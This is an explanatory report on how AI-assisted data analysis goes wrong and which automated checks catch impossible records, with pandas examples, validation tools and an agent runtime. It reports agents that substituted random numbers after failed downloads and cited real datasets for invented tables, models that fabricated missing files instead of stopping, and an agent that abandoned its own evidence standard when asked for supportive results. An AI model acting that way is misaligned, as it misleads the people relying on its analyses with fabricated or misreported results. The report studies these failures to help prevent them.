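- *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes Earth-science agents that filled variables with random numbers after a download failed. Some published invented lookup tables and cited real datasets as the source.

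Models respond very differently when information they need is missing. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) withheld every fact that a programming task required and ran each agent eight times. Anthropic's Opus stopped and reported the problem in all eight trials, Fable in six, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. OpenAI's GPT-5 never did. Haiku created the missing file itself in three trials. The task was not data analysis and the number of trials is small, but the range from 0% to 100% suggests that developers can train or instruct models to stop. The developers of the Earth-science agents now ban substitute data, so a tool that can't reach its source must report the failure and name what is missing.

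These tests show that AI systems have added a new way for made-up figures to enter ordinary work, so the verdict is "spread". They do not measure how often this happens in offices, where most files are not empty.

### One fault in a thousand reports

How errors spread matters as much as how often they occur. Suppose an organisation produces a thousand reports, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. If a different person builds each one, the errors are roughly independent, and about 20 reports will be wrong. If all thousand come from one template with a 2% chance of being faulty, either every report is right or every report is wrong.

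| | A thousand separate analyses | One shared template |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong reports | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that every report is right | Almost zero | 98% |
| Chance that every report is wrong | Almost zero | 2% |
| Chance that redoing ten random reports exposes an error | 18% | 2% |

Even when the average number of mistakes is the same, repeating one mistake across many reports carries a different risk from making scattered ones. Twenty scattered mistakes cause small, separate problems, while a thousand reports with the same mistake can mislead a whole organisation. Comparing those reports with each other won't reveal the mistake, because they all contain it.

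Redoing a single report from the original data exposes a fault in the shared template, and correcting the template corrects all thousand reports. Twenty separate mistakes would each have to be found. Sharing a template is therefore safer for an organisation that checks it thoroughly and more dangerous for one that doesn't.

Real templates often fail only on some data. A template that reads "NA" as a missing value would corrupt reports about Namibia or North America but leave the others correct, so a test on a single European report would miss the error.

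### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An organisation can save one AI-written script and run it every month, so every report shares any error in it. It can also have a model write new code for each report, or ask a second model to check the first. The evidence is that errors are not independent, which makes a second model a weaker check. If they were independent, two models that each got 2% of reports wrong would both be wrong on only 0.04%.

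*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for analysing records of what AI agents did. In one example, four models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek judged whether each of 2,737 warnings from programs that scan code for security holes was real. All four were wrong on 574 warnings. If each had made errors independently at its own rate, they would all have been wrong on about 120. An error rate of 46% for each model would give that figure (0.46⁴ × 2,737), so the models did this task badly.

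Nearly half of the 574 warnings came from one software project whose official answers look doubtful, because the code the models objected to does seem vulnerable. Without that project, all four models were wrong on 309 warnings, still almost five times the expected number of about 65.

The models may share blind spots from similar training, but this result doesn't prove it, because some warnings are harder than others and human reviewers would also tend to fail on the hard ones. The reason makes little difference to someone using a second model as a check. The result carries over less well to numerical work, because two models that wrongly answer a yes-or-no question must give the same wrong answer, while two wrong totals can differ and so reveal an error.

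Studies of data analysis have found much more variety. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models the appointment records of a Canadian province. The models had to combine the files, identify who had been reappointed, calculate rates for each department and fit a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another. The researchers ran each combination of model, instruction style and randomness setting ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

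Even runs with identical settings produced regression estimates that varied in size and sometimes in sign. Most of the variation came from how the models prepared the data. Some runs left out files, some read years differently, and some broke ties in a different order, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first. Most runs still agreed with a human analysis that there was no statistically significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion.

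The attempts were not wholly independent, however. The estimates fell into clusters, as if the models kept choosing from a few common approaches. When a model's reappointment rate differed from the human one, it was nearly always lower. Averaging many runs would not remove an error that shifts them all in the same direction. Cui and Alexander acknowledge that the human analysis may not be correct either.

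Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents can vary as much as people in how they analyze data. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question, which 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis as Codex. No agent's statistical model exactly matched any human team's, but the estimates were broadly similar, and most agreed with the human result that there was no clear effect.

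When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs reporting support rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. The agent had dropped its own rule for deciding when the evidence counted as support. An organisation that put such an instruction in a shared template would probably bias every report in the same direction.

These studies may be consistent with the clinical one, in which six runs made the same mistake. Models seem to repeat an error when a task has one obvious piece of code to write, and to produce different results when it calls for many small choices. This is a guess from a handful of studies. If it is right, running an analysis several times would reveal where the instructions are vague, but not whether an answer the runs agree on is correct.

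### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The best-documented case of a single AI script applied to thousands of decisions is from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits programs for veterans. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, and the VA had about 90,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, joined Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on 17 March. The next day he wrote the first version of a tool to sort the contracts, using AI to help write the code.

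The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice. On the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. On the second, it decided whether the VA could do without the contract. If so, the tool labelled it "MUNCHABLE". More than 2,000 contracts on the list had that label.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list and published its findings in June 2025. The model had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only $35,000. According to WeSalute, a website for veterans, the VA put the total value of its contracts at more than $67 billion. If the tool's figures had been right, about 1% of the contracts would have accounted for roughly half of that total. Comparing the sum of these values with the total, or counting repeated values, would have exposed the mistake.

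ProPublica separately analyzed the model's instructions, which lets us distinguish mistakes in the tool's design from mistakes the model made while reading.

| What went wrong | Source of the error | Error class |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words | Code | Wrong selection of data |
| Some documents were outdated versions with larger amounts | Choice of input | Wrong selection of data |
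| The instructions did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits" | Instructions | Wrong method or definition |
| The model took an irrelevant number on the page for the contract's value | Model's reading | Mismatched entity |
| The model found no details about a contract and still judged it dispensable | Model's reading, with no check in the code | Default value taken as fact |

The last row concerns a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had entered "not found" in every field, then treated the missing information as evidence, reasoning that nothing showed the contract to be essential.

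ProPublica does not explain why $34 million came up so often. Many contracts may contain the same standard text with that number, but nobody has shown this. The model did not need to read the contract values, because a public database of government spending already listed them.

Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already paid for. Current models can read far longer documents, so they would probably avoid the cut-off and many of the misreadings, but they would still need information about what the VA considers essential. When his team clarified the instructions in response to earlier errors, it addressed only contracts the model had failed to flag, not those it had flagged wrongly.

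The case is limited evidence about AI-written code because nobody has published which lines AI wrote. The worst faults also came from a person's decisions about what to ask and what text to supply, so a careful programmer could have written every line by hand and got the same result.

The harm is also uncertain. ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. It later reported that Democrats on a Senate committee had counted 655 cancelled contracts. The tool cannot have caused all of those cancellations, because DOGE was already choosing contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived. Two senators then asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

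Lavingia and the VA say that staff reviewed every contract on the list before cancelling any, and Lavingia says staff corrected the values that were wrong. He told ProPublica: "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The review may have been thorough, but VA staff said that in an earlier round of cuts, one of them had only a few hours to defend a contract. An internal email from that period limited each justification to 255 characters. The Global Investigative Journalism Network reports in *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* that the VA had not disclosed that AI helped choose the contracts. Outsiders therefore had no particular reason to check for such errors.

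### How well do people catch errors in AI-made analyses?

Staff review protects an organisation only if staff can see what is wrong. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used data in their jobs but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Ten of them reviewed eight analyses by Meta's Llama 3.1 of a television company's sales. They read a plain-language account of each analysis instead of the code, and the researchers had corrected the accounts to match the code.

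Each task included a warning to participants that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Even so, the group did not consistently catch any flaw, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad decision. They were better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones. Most did not notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. Noticing this takes knowledge of marketing rather than statistics.

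In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten reviewers noticed. In a second survey, 18 new people saw the AI's method as numbered steps. Eight of the nine who saw only the steps noticed the error, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives to each step. Groups this small can differ that much by chance, so the result justifies trying clearer layouts but doesn't prove that they work. The study also doesn't report an overall detection rate to compare with the 60% for planted errors in spreadsheets.

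Seeing the code can make people more confident without making them better informed. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people to rate the accuracy of ten correct statements about visits to a shopping website, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 0.93 without any explanation and 2.44 with the Python code beside the statements, even though 17 of the 30 people who saw the code were beginners at programming or had never done any. People who saw a simple diagram of the analysis steps gave an average rating of 2.55 and reported a better understanding of the process than those who saw code.

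The researchers then tested 90 new people, with errors in four of the ten statements. In one, the AI was meant to report how visitors aged 45 to 70 reached the site, but it left out the age filter, so its figure of 45% from email described visitors of all ages. People who saw the diagram rated the wrong statements as less accurate than did people who saw code or nothing. But the diagram marked each error in red, so the experiment mainly shows that people believe a warning, and a person or program still has to find the error before it can be marked.

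Outside such tests, people may hardly check at all. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, recorded only three attempts to verify the data. Several participants said they trusted a chart because it looked clear, including one whose charts averaged 2.4 design flaws.

No study here measures whether review in offices keeps up with AI's output, but a rough calculation suggests that keeping up would be hard. Yang and colleagues mention FARS, a fully automated research system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. Careful software inspectors read 100 to 200 lines of code an hour, so one inspector could check 230 to 460 lines in the time FARS took to write a paper. A firm could hire more inspectors or check only the analyses that matter most.

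AI could also review the code, but recent results are poor. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests one at a time finished only about half of the chains, because they built on earlier mistakes they had not noticed. When the researchers asked agents to review code, they could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. Agent-written code that had passed verification was nearly as good a foundation for later work as code written by people, so the weak point was the checking.

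## Which automated checks catch records that cannot be true?

People and AI reviewers both miss many errors, but a program can apply the same test to every record in a file. A plausibility check like this finds only errors that break its rule, so an analyst needs several kinds.

Suppose an analyst has a file of 10,000 shipments that the United States imported in one year. Here are six of them, with invented details:

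| Row | Origin | Product | Shipped | Arrived | Value ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AU | Beef | 2 May | 30 May | 410,000 |
| 2 | NF | Machine parts | 6 May | 24 May | 100,000 |
| 3 | HM | Electrical equipment | 9 May | 5 June | 60,000 |
| 4 | GB | Whisky | 12 May | 1 May | 85,000 |
| 5 | XQ | Toys | 14 May | 10 June | 30,000 |
| 6 | NZ | Wool | 20 May | 15 June | −70,000 |

AU is Australia, NF is Norfolk Island, HM is the Heard and McDonald Islands, GB is Britain and NZ is New Zealand. No country has the code XQ. Row 2 is really a British cargo from Norfolk in England, and row 3 lists an uninhabited place as its origin.

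The rules below use pandas. `trade[...]` selects the rows that meet the condition in the brackets, and `~` means "not". A second table, `places`, lists every official country code and the population of that place.

### Membership and range

A membership check tests whether a value appears on a list of allowed values:

```
bad = trade[~trade["origin"].isin(places["code"])]
```

Checking each value against a list of allowed codes catches XQ. With a list of approved gene symbols, the same rule would catch "2-Sep" in a gene column. But it passes the two island codes, NF and HM, because both are genuine. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a red product recorded as blue. Blue is an allowed colour, so only a comparison with the product itself would reveal the error.

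The list can also be wrong. If the analyst loads `places` with pandas' default settings, Namibia's code, NA, becomes a missing value. Every genuine shipment from Namibia in a correctly loaded trade table then fails the check.

A range check sets a lower and an upper limit:

```
bad = trade[~trade["value"].between(1, 500_000_000)]
```

A range check catches the negative value in row 6. Its upper limit has to be high because a single aircraft can be very expensive, so a placeholder such as 9999 passes.

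Range checks work better when the limits have a physical meaning. The Los Angeles police map, which put crimes it could not place at a default point, also put some city crimes as far away as Lancaster and Catalina Island, according to the Los Angeles Times. A rough box around the city would have caught those:

```
inside = (crimes["lat"].between(33.7, 34.4)
          & crimes["lon"].between(-118.7, -118.1))
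bad = crimes[~inside]
```

It would also have caught the crimes later mapped to latitude and longitude zero, but not those at the original default point, which was in the middle of the city.

### Agreement between fields

Two values can each look fine and still contradict each other. The whisky in row 4 arrived 11 days before it left:

```
day = pd.Timedelta(days=1)
bad = trade[trade["arrived"] < trade["shipped"] - day]
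```

A violation shows that one of the dates is wrong but not which one. The rule allows an arrival date one day before the departure date because of the international date line. A plane that leaves Auckland just after midnight on 2 May lands in Los Angeles on 1 May, local time.

Fields can also come from different tables. To find goods from places where nobody lives, the analyst joins the population figures to the shipments:

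```
merged = trade.merge(places, left_on="origin",
                     right_on="code", how="left")
bad = merged[~(merged["population"] > 0)
             & (merged["product"] != "Fish")]
```

This population rule catches row 3, the electrical equipment from Heard and McDonald. The condition is "not above zero" instead of "equal to zero" because XQ has no population figure. A missing value does not equal zero, so the simpler condition would let row 5 through. The rule exempts fish because two companies fish the waters around the islands, and somebody might record their catch as an export.

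Norfolk Island has about 2,200 residents, so row 2 passes. A limit on imports per resident would not help either, because the $100,000 cargo comes to about $45 per person, and a limit low enough to catch that would also flag much of the world's ordinary trade.

If the file also recorded where each ship was loaded, comparing that port with the country of origin might expose the error in row 2, because the cargo left from a British port. But goods made in one country often leave from another, so this rule would flag many correct records too.

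### Counts before and after each step

The next check tests whether a step in the data pipeline has lost or duplicated records. After the join above, the table should have as many rows as before and the same total value:

```
assert len(merged) == len(trade)
assert merged["value"].sum() == trade["value"].sum()
```

An `assert` line stops the program if the statement after it is false. If the analyst had used an inner join, row 5 would have disappeared, because XQ is not in `places`. If `places` listed Australia twice, every Australian shipment would appear twice. The second line checks the total because a join that drops one row and duplicates another leaves the count unchanged but usually changes the total.

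A filter is supposed to remove rows, so the test is whether the rows kept and the rows removed add up to the original number. When someone splits a table into shipments above and below $50,000, shipments with no recorded value end up in neither part, and the sum is too low.

Counts cannot show what happened before the first one. England's missing coronavirus cases were already gone when the rest of the pipeline received the file. But a truncated file often has a telltale length, because it ends exactly at one of Excel's two row limits:

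```
assert len(trade) + 1 not in (65_536, 1_048_576)
```

The 1 is for the header row. These counts don't catch the islands' wrong country codes, because a row with the wrong code is still one row.

### Pile-ups on one value

Default values tend to collect in one place. On the Los Angeles map, 1,380 crimes, or 4% of the total, were at a single point. This rule looks for points with more than 1% of all crimes and more than 20 different addresses:

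```
points = crimes.groupby(["lat", "lon"], dropna=False).agg(
    n=("address", "size"), addresses=("address", "nunique"))
odd = points[(points["n"] > 0.01 * len(crimes))
             & (points["addresses"] > 20)]
```

The addresses matter because some real places have many crimes. A shopping centre might have hundreds in six months, but nearly all would have the same address. Crimes with addresses all over a city share the same coordinates only because the software could not place them. The setting `dropna=False` keeps crimes with blank coordinates in the count.

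The rule would have worked even on the seven days of data that the public map showed at a time. In an average week, about 53 of roughly 1,330 crimes appeared at the default point, which is still 4%.

For other columns, a list of the most common values is often enough. For the Veterans Affairs contracts, `contracts["value"].value_counts().head()` would have put $34 million at or near the top. Pile-up tests miss errors spread over many values, such as the crimes the Los Angeles software moved dozens of blocks north, and one-off errors, such as the Norfolk cargo.

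### Change from the last period

This rule compares each place's total with the previous year's:

```
now = trade.groupby("origin")["value"].sum()
before = last_year.groupby("origin")["value"].sum()
ratio = now.div(before, fill_value=0)
odd = ratio[(ratio > 2) | (ratio < 0.5)]
```

If last year's file had nothing from Norfolk Island, any trade this year makes the year-on-year ratio infinite, and the rule flags the island. If importers make the same mistake every year, the totals look steady and the rule misses the error. The rule also raises false alarms for small places, because one genuine cargo can double their trade.

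Fixed limits such as "twice last year" don't account for how much a figure normally varies. Schelter and colleagues instead measure how far a figure is from its past average in standard deviations, which reflect the usual spread. Their sample code gives a warning when the size of a new batch of data is more than three standard deviations from the average, and an error when it is more than four. If batches average 10,000 rows with a standard deviation of 200, the warning comes below 9,400 or above 10,600. A batch missing 15% of its rows would trigger an error, but it would pass if the standard deviation were 1,000.

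Regular patterns are another difficulty. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) note in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* that Monday's data often differ from Sunday's for good reasons. Their system, built for a large technology company, compares each day with several separate earlier days, both weekdays and weekends, instead of only with the day before or one average.

### Reconciliation with an independent source

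Row 2 has now passed almost every test that uses the file itself. Its code is valid, its value is ordinary, its dates are in order and people live on the island. To find the error, the analyst needs a second source. Trade has a natural one, because the exporting country and the importing country should both record each transaction. Suppose, for simplicity, that the shipments below are the whole year's trade:

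| Origin | Imports in US records | Exports to the US in the partner's records |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | $410,000 | $390,000 |
| Norfolk Island | $100,000 | $0 |
| Heard and McDonald Islands | $60,000 | no records |
| Britain | $85,000 | $185,000 |

Australia's small gap could come from freight and insurance, if one side includes them and the other doesn't. Norfolk Island's own records don't show its supposed exports, while Britain's records show an extra $100,000, which suggests the cargo came from Britain. In real statistics, $100,000 would be too small to notice among Britain's tens of billions, so only the island's side of the mismatch would stand out.

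The rule has to treat a missing record differently from a zero:

```
for each origin in the US records:
    if the partner publishes no export records: "cannot check"
    else if it shows no exports to the US:      "flag"
    else if the totals differ by over 25%:      "flag"
```

Without the first condition, the check would repeat the error of taking a default value as fact, because a partner that has not published its data would look like one that exported nothing.

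Two countries' records of the same trade often differ widely. *Tackling Discrepancies in Trade Data* (Bustos, Jackson and colleagues, Harvard Growth Lab, 2025) examined every pair of countries in 2010. In about 31% of pairs, both countries reported the trade, and in nearly two-thirds of those, their figures differed by more than 25%. In another 10% only the importer reported it, and in 9.3% only the exporter did. Some differences arise because goods leave in December and arrive in January, so the two countries count them in different years. But most of the gaps are too large for such reasons to explain, and the share of large gaps has grown since the 1960s.

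A 25% rule would therefore flag most of the world's trade. Bustos and colleagues reconcile the two reports by scoring each country's reliability and taking a weighted average. This makes sense when both reports are imperfect measurements of the same trade, but less sense when one is right and the other has the wrong label. With equal weights, Norfolk Island would still have $50,000 of exports that never happened.

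Recalculating the result without the doubtful record is a more useful way to choose which mismatches to investigate. Removing a single $100,000 cargo can cut Norfolk Island's rate under the 2025 tariff formula from 29% to 10% but would not change Britain's, so the Norfolk Island record is worth checking first.

EveryBlock, the website that had copied the Los Angeles police map's errors, adopted a reconciliation check in April 2009. Gahran (2009) quotes its founder, Adrian Holovaty, on how it worked. The site converted each crime's written address into coordinates itself and compared the result with the police's point:

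```
if distance(police_point, own_point) > 375 metres:
    leave the crime off the map
    publish a note on its page explaining why
```

Paloma Street and Adams Boulevard are much more than 375 metres from the old default point, so the check would have caught crimes that the police software had moved from there. The check needs some tolerance because different applications use different methods to place addresses, according to a comment quoted by Poynter (2009). It also depends on the two sources being independent. If a police officer leaves the "W." out of "W. 68th St.", both programs may choose the same wrong street.

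EveryBlock also added an "Unknown" row to its charts, with the number and percentage of records it could not assign to a neighbourhood. In Philadelphia, this was 35 crimes in 30 days, or 1%. The row mixes crimes the software could not place with crimes outside the neighbourhood boundaries, but it shows readers that the other rows are incomplete.

### Why most alarms can be false

A check that is right about 99% of good records can still produce mostly false alarms, because impossible records are usually rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 shipments are impossible. A check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

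- true alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, about one in twelve, point to bad records. Checking all 109 at five minutes each would take about nine hours.

Two measures describe such a check. Recall is the share of bad records it catches, here 90%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, here 8%. Catching the tenth record would raise precision only to 9%. Cutting false alarms helps far more:

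| Good records wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Precision also depends on the share of records that are impossible. If 500 of the 10,000 records were impossible, the original check would produce 450 true alarms and 95 false ones, for a precision of 83%. A check that worked well in a test with many planted errors may therefore produce mostly false alarms on a file with few errors.

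Adding rules produces more false alarms. If 20 independent rules each flag 1% of good records, 18% of good records fail at least one, which is about 1,800 false alarms in this file. A rule such as "nobody lives there" has few exceptions and can run on every record, but one such as "twice last year's total" needs more care.

Shankar and colleagues report that an earlier tool raised too many alarms, so engineers at the company had to adjust its alarm limits by hand and eventually abandoned it. They therefore judged new methods by their precision when recall was 90%. In their case study, their own method was on average about twice as precise as an earlier one. But the data had caused trouble on 17% to 59% of days, depending on the dataset and the definition of trouble, so their precision figures would not carry over to files where one record in a thousand is bad.

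They also found that a single fault can set off many alarms. Their data had tens of thousands of columns, many of which measured nearly the same thing, so the system grouped related columns and raised an alarm only when a whole group looked wrong. In one case, engineers had tried for several days to find out why a model was performing badly. The most abnormal group contained many audio columns, which pointed to an audio bug. In the trade file, grouping alarms by rule and country code would turn hundreds of failed Namibian rows into a single line, and the analyst would probably guess the cause.

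### Tools that run the checks

Several free tools let programmers write such rules without coding each calculation. Deequ, which Schelter and colleagues built at Amazon, runs what they call "unit tests" for data, after the small tests that programmers write for code. In the notation of their paper, some rules for the trade file would look like this:

```
Check(Level.Error)
  .isComplete("origin")
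  .isInRange("origin", codes)
  .isNonNegative("value")
Check(Level.Warning)
  .isLessThan("shipped", "arrived")
```

In this notation, `isInRange` also accepts a list of allowed values, so it serves as the membership check. The date rule only produces a warning, because it would flag the plane from Auckland and any cargo that left and arrived on the same day. Deequ turns each rule into a measurement, such as the share of rows with an allowed code, and reports the figure if the rule fails. In the paper's sample output, 83.3% of rows had an allowed value in a column that should have contained only "hi" and "lo". Deequ also stores past measurements to compare with new data. According to AWS's *Test data quality at scale with Deequ*, Amazon's cloud business has offered Glue Data Quality, a commercial service based on Deequ, since 2023.

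Google's TensorFlow Data Validation compares statistics about new data with a schema, which describes what each column should contain. When the two differ, developers correct the data or, if the change is legitimate, such as a newly created country code, update the schema (TensorFlow, 2018). *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of Google's product teams use the system, which checks several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data a day.

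Great Expectations is a Python tool with a large collection of ready-made checks. In one example, *expect column values to be in set* tests whether six values are all 2 or 3. One of them is 1, so the check fails and reports one unexpected value, 16.7% of the column.

Great Expectations' *Manage Expectations* describes a setting called `mostly`, which lets a check pass if a given share of rows meets its condition. This reduces false alarms but is dangerous when checking for impossible records. With `mostly` at 0.99, the trade file could contain 100 invalid country codes and still pass. The 10 impossible shipments would also pass, because they make up only 0.1% of the file. The setting suits columns where some gaps are normal, such as customers' phone numbers.

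Deequ can also suggest rules from existing data. If a column has only a few different values, it proposes allowing only those values in future data. But if the old trade data contain exports from Heard and McDonald Islands, the suggested list will include the code HM, and the rule will allow the same error in new data. Schelter and colleagues say a person should review the suggestions.

A tool checks only what somebody has written a rule for. In *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) planted eight kinds of defect in purchasing data, 100 of each, and ran a set of rules on them. The rules caught every defect of five kinds, including outdated prices and missing fields. They caught none of the other three kinds, which included silent changes of unit and prices that were wrong but believable. No rule compared units or looked for unusual prices, so the results show gaps in the rules more than limits of automated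 checking.

### Rules learned from other tables

Writing rules for every column takes time, so some researchers try to learn them from large collections of other people's tables. *Auto-Test* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) learned rules from three collections of roughly 250,000 to 300,000 columns each. Each rule has a condition that determines which columns it applies to, a limit beyond which a value counts as an error, and a confidence score.

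One rule checks columns of city names. It uses software that turns text into points in space, placing words with similar meanings close together. If at least 80% of a column's values lie within a distance of 1.2 from "seattle", the rule treats the column as a list of cities and flags any value more than 1.35 away, with a confidence of 0.88. In one real column, it flagged the misspelling "farimont" but not "shakopee", an uncommon but real name whose distance falls between the two limits.

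There is a gap between the limits because rare values often look like errors. Simpler methods wrongly flagged the first name Omayra and the city of Antioch. Chen and colleagues generated more than 100,000 candidate rules with different limits. By default, they kept at most 500, choosing rules to catch as many artificial errors as possible while keeping the estimated false-alarm rate low.

They tested the rules on 1,200 columns from real spreadsheets and 1,200 from database tables, of which only 47 and 40 contained errors. They report an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

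F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

With precision at 80%, the F1 score was 0.34 for the spreadsheets. Solving for recall gives

R = (0.34 × 0.8) ÷ (2 × 0.8 − 0.34) ≈ 22%

When 80% of alarms are real, the rules miss about four in five errors in spreadsheets and nearly nine in ten in database tables, where the score of 0.21 corresponds to a recall of about 12%.

The alternatives did worse on this measure. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 found about 80% of the errors but raised so many false alarms, especially on abbreviations and code names, that it never reached 80% precision. Two commercial products for finding errors in tables did not reach it either. Newer language models might do much better, but this study did not test them.

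The tests covered only text columns, so they do not show how well such rules would find a 9999 in a column of prices. The method also checks whether a value fits its column, not whether the record is true, so it could accept a wrong NF in a column of country codes because NF is a valid code.

### Block, hold back or warn?

Deequ classifies failed checks as errors or warnings, and Great Expectations classifies them as critical failures, warnings or information. Great Expectations treats a failure as critical unless the user chooses otherwise. It also treats a check that could not run as critical, which is a good default because a check that crashes silently looks the same as one that passed. Great Expectations' *Trigger actions* describes how users can make each level start a different response, such as a notification.

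A failed check should block the whole output when its rule has no legitimate exceptions and the fault could affect every figure. One example is a join that changes the number of rows, since nobody can tell which results are still right. A total that has doubled since last year should only trigger a warning, because it may be correct.

Blocking data that fails a check can also do harm. Shankar and colleagues worked with models that engineers regularly retrain on new data. If a false alarm stops the retraining, the company keeps using an outdated model. In England, holding back an incomplete file of coronavirus cases would have stopped contact tracers from calling the people listed in it. The right response would have been to pass on the available cases at once and raise an urgent alarm about the rest.

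With faulty individual records, an analyst can often hold back only those records, as EveryBlock did by keeping doubtful crimes off the map but leaving their pages online. In the trade file, the analyst can mark the shipments that fail the population rule and calculate the total both ways:

```
merged["problem"] = ""
merged.loc[~(merged["population"] > 0), "problem"] = "no residents"
total_all = merged["value"].sum()
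total_kept = merged.loc[merged["problem"] == "", "value"].sum()
```

If both totals lead to the same decision, the doubtful records can wait. If not, someone has to find the correct values before anyone acts. Besanson's system also replaces faulty values with approved ones, but it leaves the original data unchanged, so a person can undo the replacements.

Deleting flagged records is risky because some of them are rare but true. If the Social Security Administration had deleted everyone aged 100 or more with no recorded death from its main file of Social Security numbers and stopped their payments, it would have removed millions of dead people but also cut off about 44,000 people who were receiving money, many of whom were probably alive. Its actual rule, which stops payments above the age of 115, affects almost nobody living. Deletion can also be unfair. A method that mistakes uncommon names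 for errors would remove people whose names were rare in the tables it learned from, and the remaining data would look cleaner.

### Which check for which error?

The table matches the checks to the eight error classes, with the kind of case that would still get through.

| Error class | Most useful checks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or range | Reconciliation, row count beside each result | An error too small to move the total noticeably |
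| Wrong selection of data | Range check on dates after filtering, reconciliation | A wrong choice that the second source shares |
| Dropped records | Counts and totals before and after each step, reconciliation with the sender | Losses before the first count, if the sender keeps no total |
| Silent type conversion | Membership check, count of blanks before and after loading | A changed value that is also on the list |
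| Default value taken as fact | Pile-up test, range check | A believable default that appears only a few times |
| Mislabelled or mismatched entity | Agreement between fields, reconciliation | A valid label with an ordinary value and no second record |
| Wrong method or definition | Reconciliation with a figure that someone calculated separately | The same wrong definition in both calculations |
| Invented data | Row counts against the original file, reconciliation | A believable figure with no source to compare it with |

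## Can checks built into an AI agent stop wrong results before anyone acts on them?

Developers can build checks into the software that carries out an AI agent's steps, so that the checks run every time, whereas an analyst has to remember to run a plausibility check. In a test on 1,054 tasks, an agent with built-in checks made 29% fewer silent errors than one that only reviewed its own work, but more than a quarter of the answers it delivered were still wrong. Over half of those errors came from choosing the wrong data, which software can rarely detect, so a person still has to decide whether to release a result.

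### How the RADAR runtime works

The RADAR runtime, which Yan and colleagues built, sits between a language model and the data. The model submits each step as one of eight types of operation, such as loading a table or running a query, and the runtime keeps a record of what each step found. For the manager's question about sales per paying customer, the process might go like this:

1. The agent asks to load the orders file. The runtime loads it and records the column names, the number of rows and a preview.
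2. The agent asks to inspect the region column. The runtime records the values, how often each occurs and the share of blanks.
3. The agent submits an SQL query and names the tables it uses. Before running the query, the runtime compares it with the records of those tables.
4. If the query conflicts with the records, the runtime rejects it and returns the evidence, with hints for revising it. Otherwise it runs the query and records the size and columns of the result.
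5. The agent submits an answer. The runtime checks that it is of the right type and that any required files exist.

The runtime also tracks how much of each file it has read, so the agent doesn't mistake a preview for the whole table.

Under one rule, when a query joins two tables that each have several rows and gives no condition for pairing them, the runtime asks the agent to add one or confirm that it wants every combination. This stopped the join that had turned two top-five rankings into 25 rows. Another rule rejects column names that do not exist. If a filter or join returns no rows, the runtime reports which values and keys failed to match, but the agent decides what to do, because an empty result can be correct.

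### When does it reject "United States"?

Suppose a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", and the agent filters for "United States". The query would run and find nothing. The runtime rejects it, but only if it has a complete list of the column's values. It tests this with the condition

0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here d is the number of different non-blank values in the column, and τ is the longest list the runtime will make. L is the list it has, and set(L) is L without repeats. In this column d is 2 and L has two different entries, so L is complete. "United States" is not in L, so the runtime rejects the query and shows the agent the two real values.

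If the agent has seen only a preview containing "USA" and "Canada", "United States" might still appear further down, so the runtime skips the rule and runs the query. It does the same for a column with too many values to list. This avoids false alarms but lets some errors through.

The rule also doesn't catch a wrong filter value that exists in the data. If some rows contain "USA" and others "United States", a filter for "United States" passes and leaves out every "USA" row. In the orders example, the rule would catch a filter for NA if the loading step had erased that code, since the complete list would be EU and AP. But a query that groups the orders by region has no filter value to check. The record would show that a quarter of the regions were blank, and the agent would have to act on that itself.

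### What the runtime changed

Yan and colleagues compared the runtime with DS-STAR, the agent whose silent errors they had audited. Both used the same cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Result on 1,054 tasks | DS-STAR | RADAR runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No answer delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
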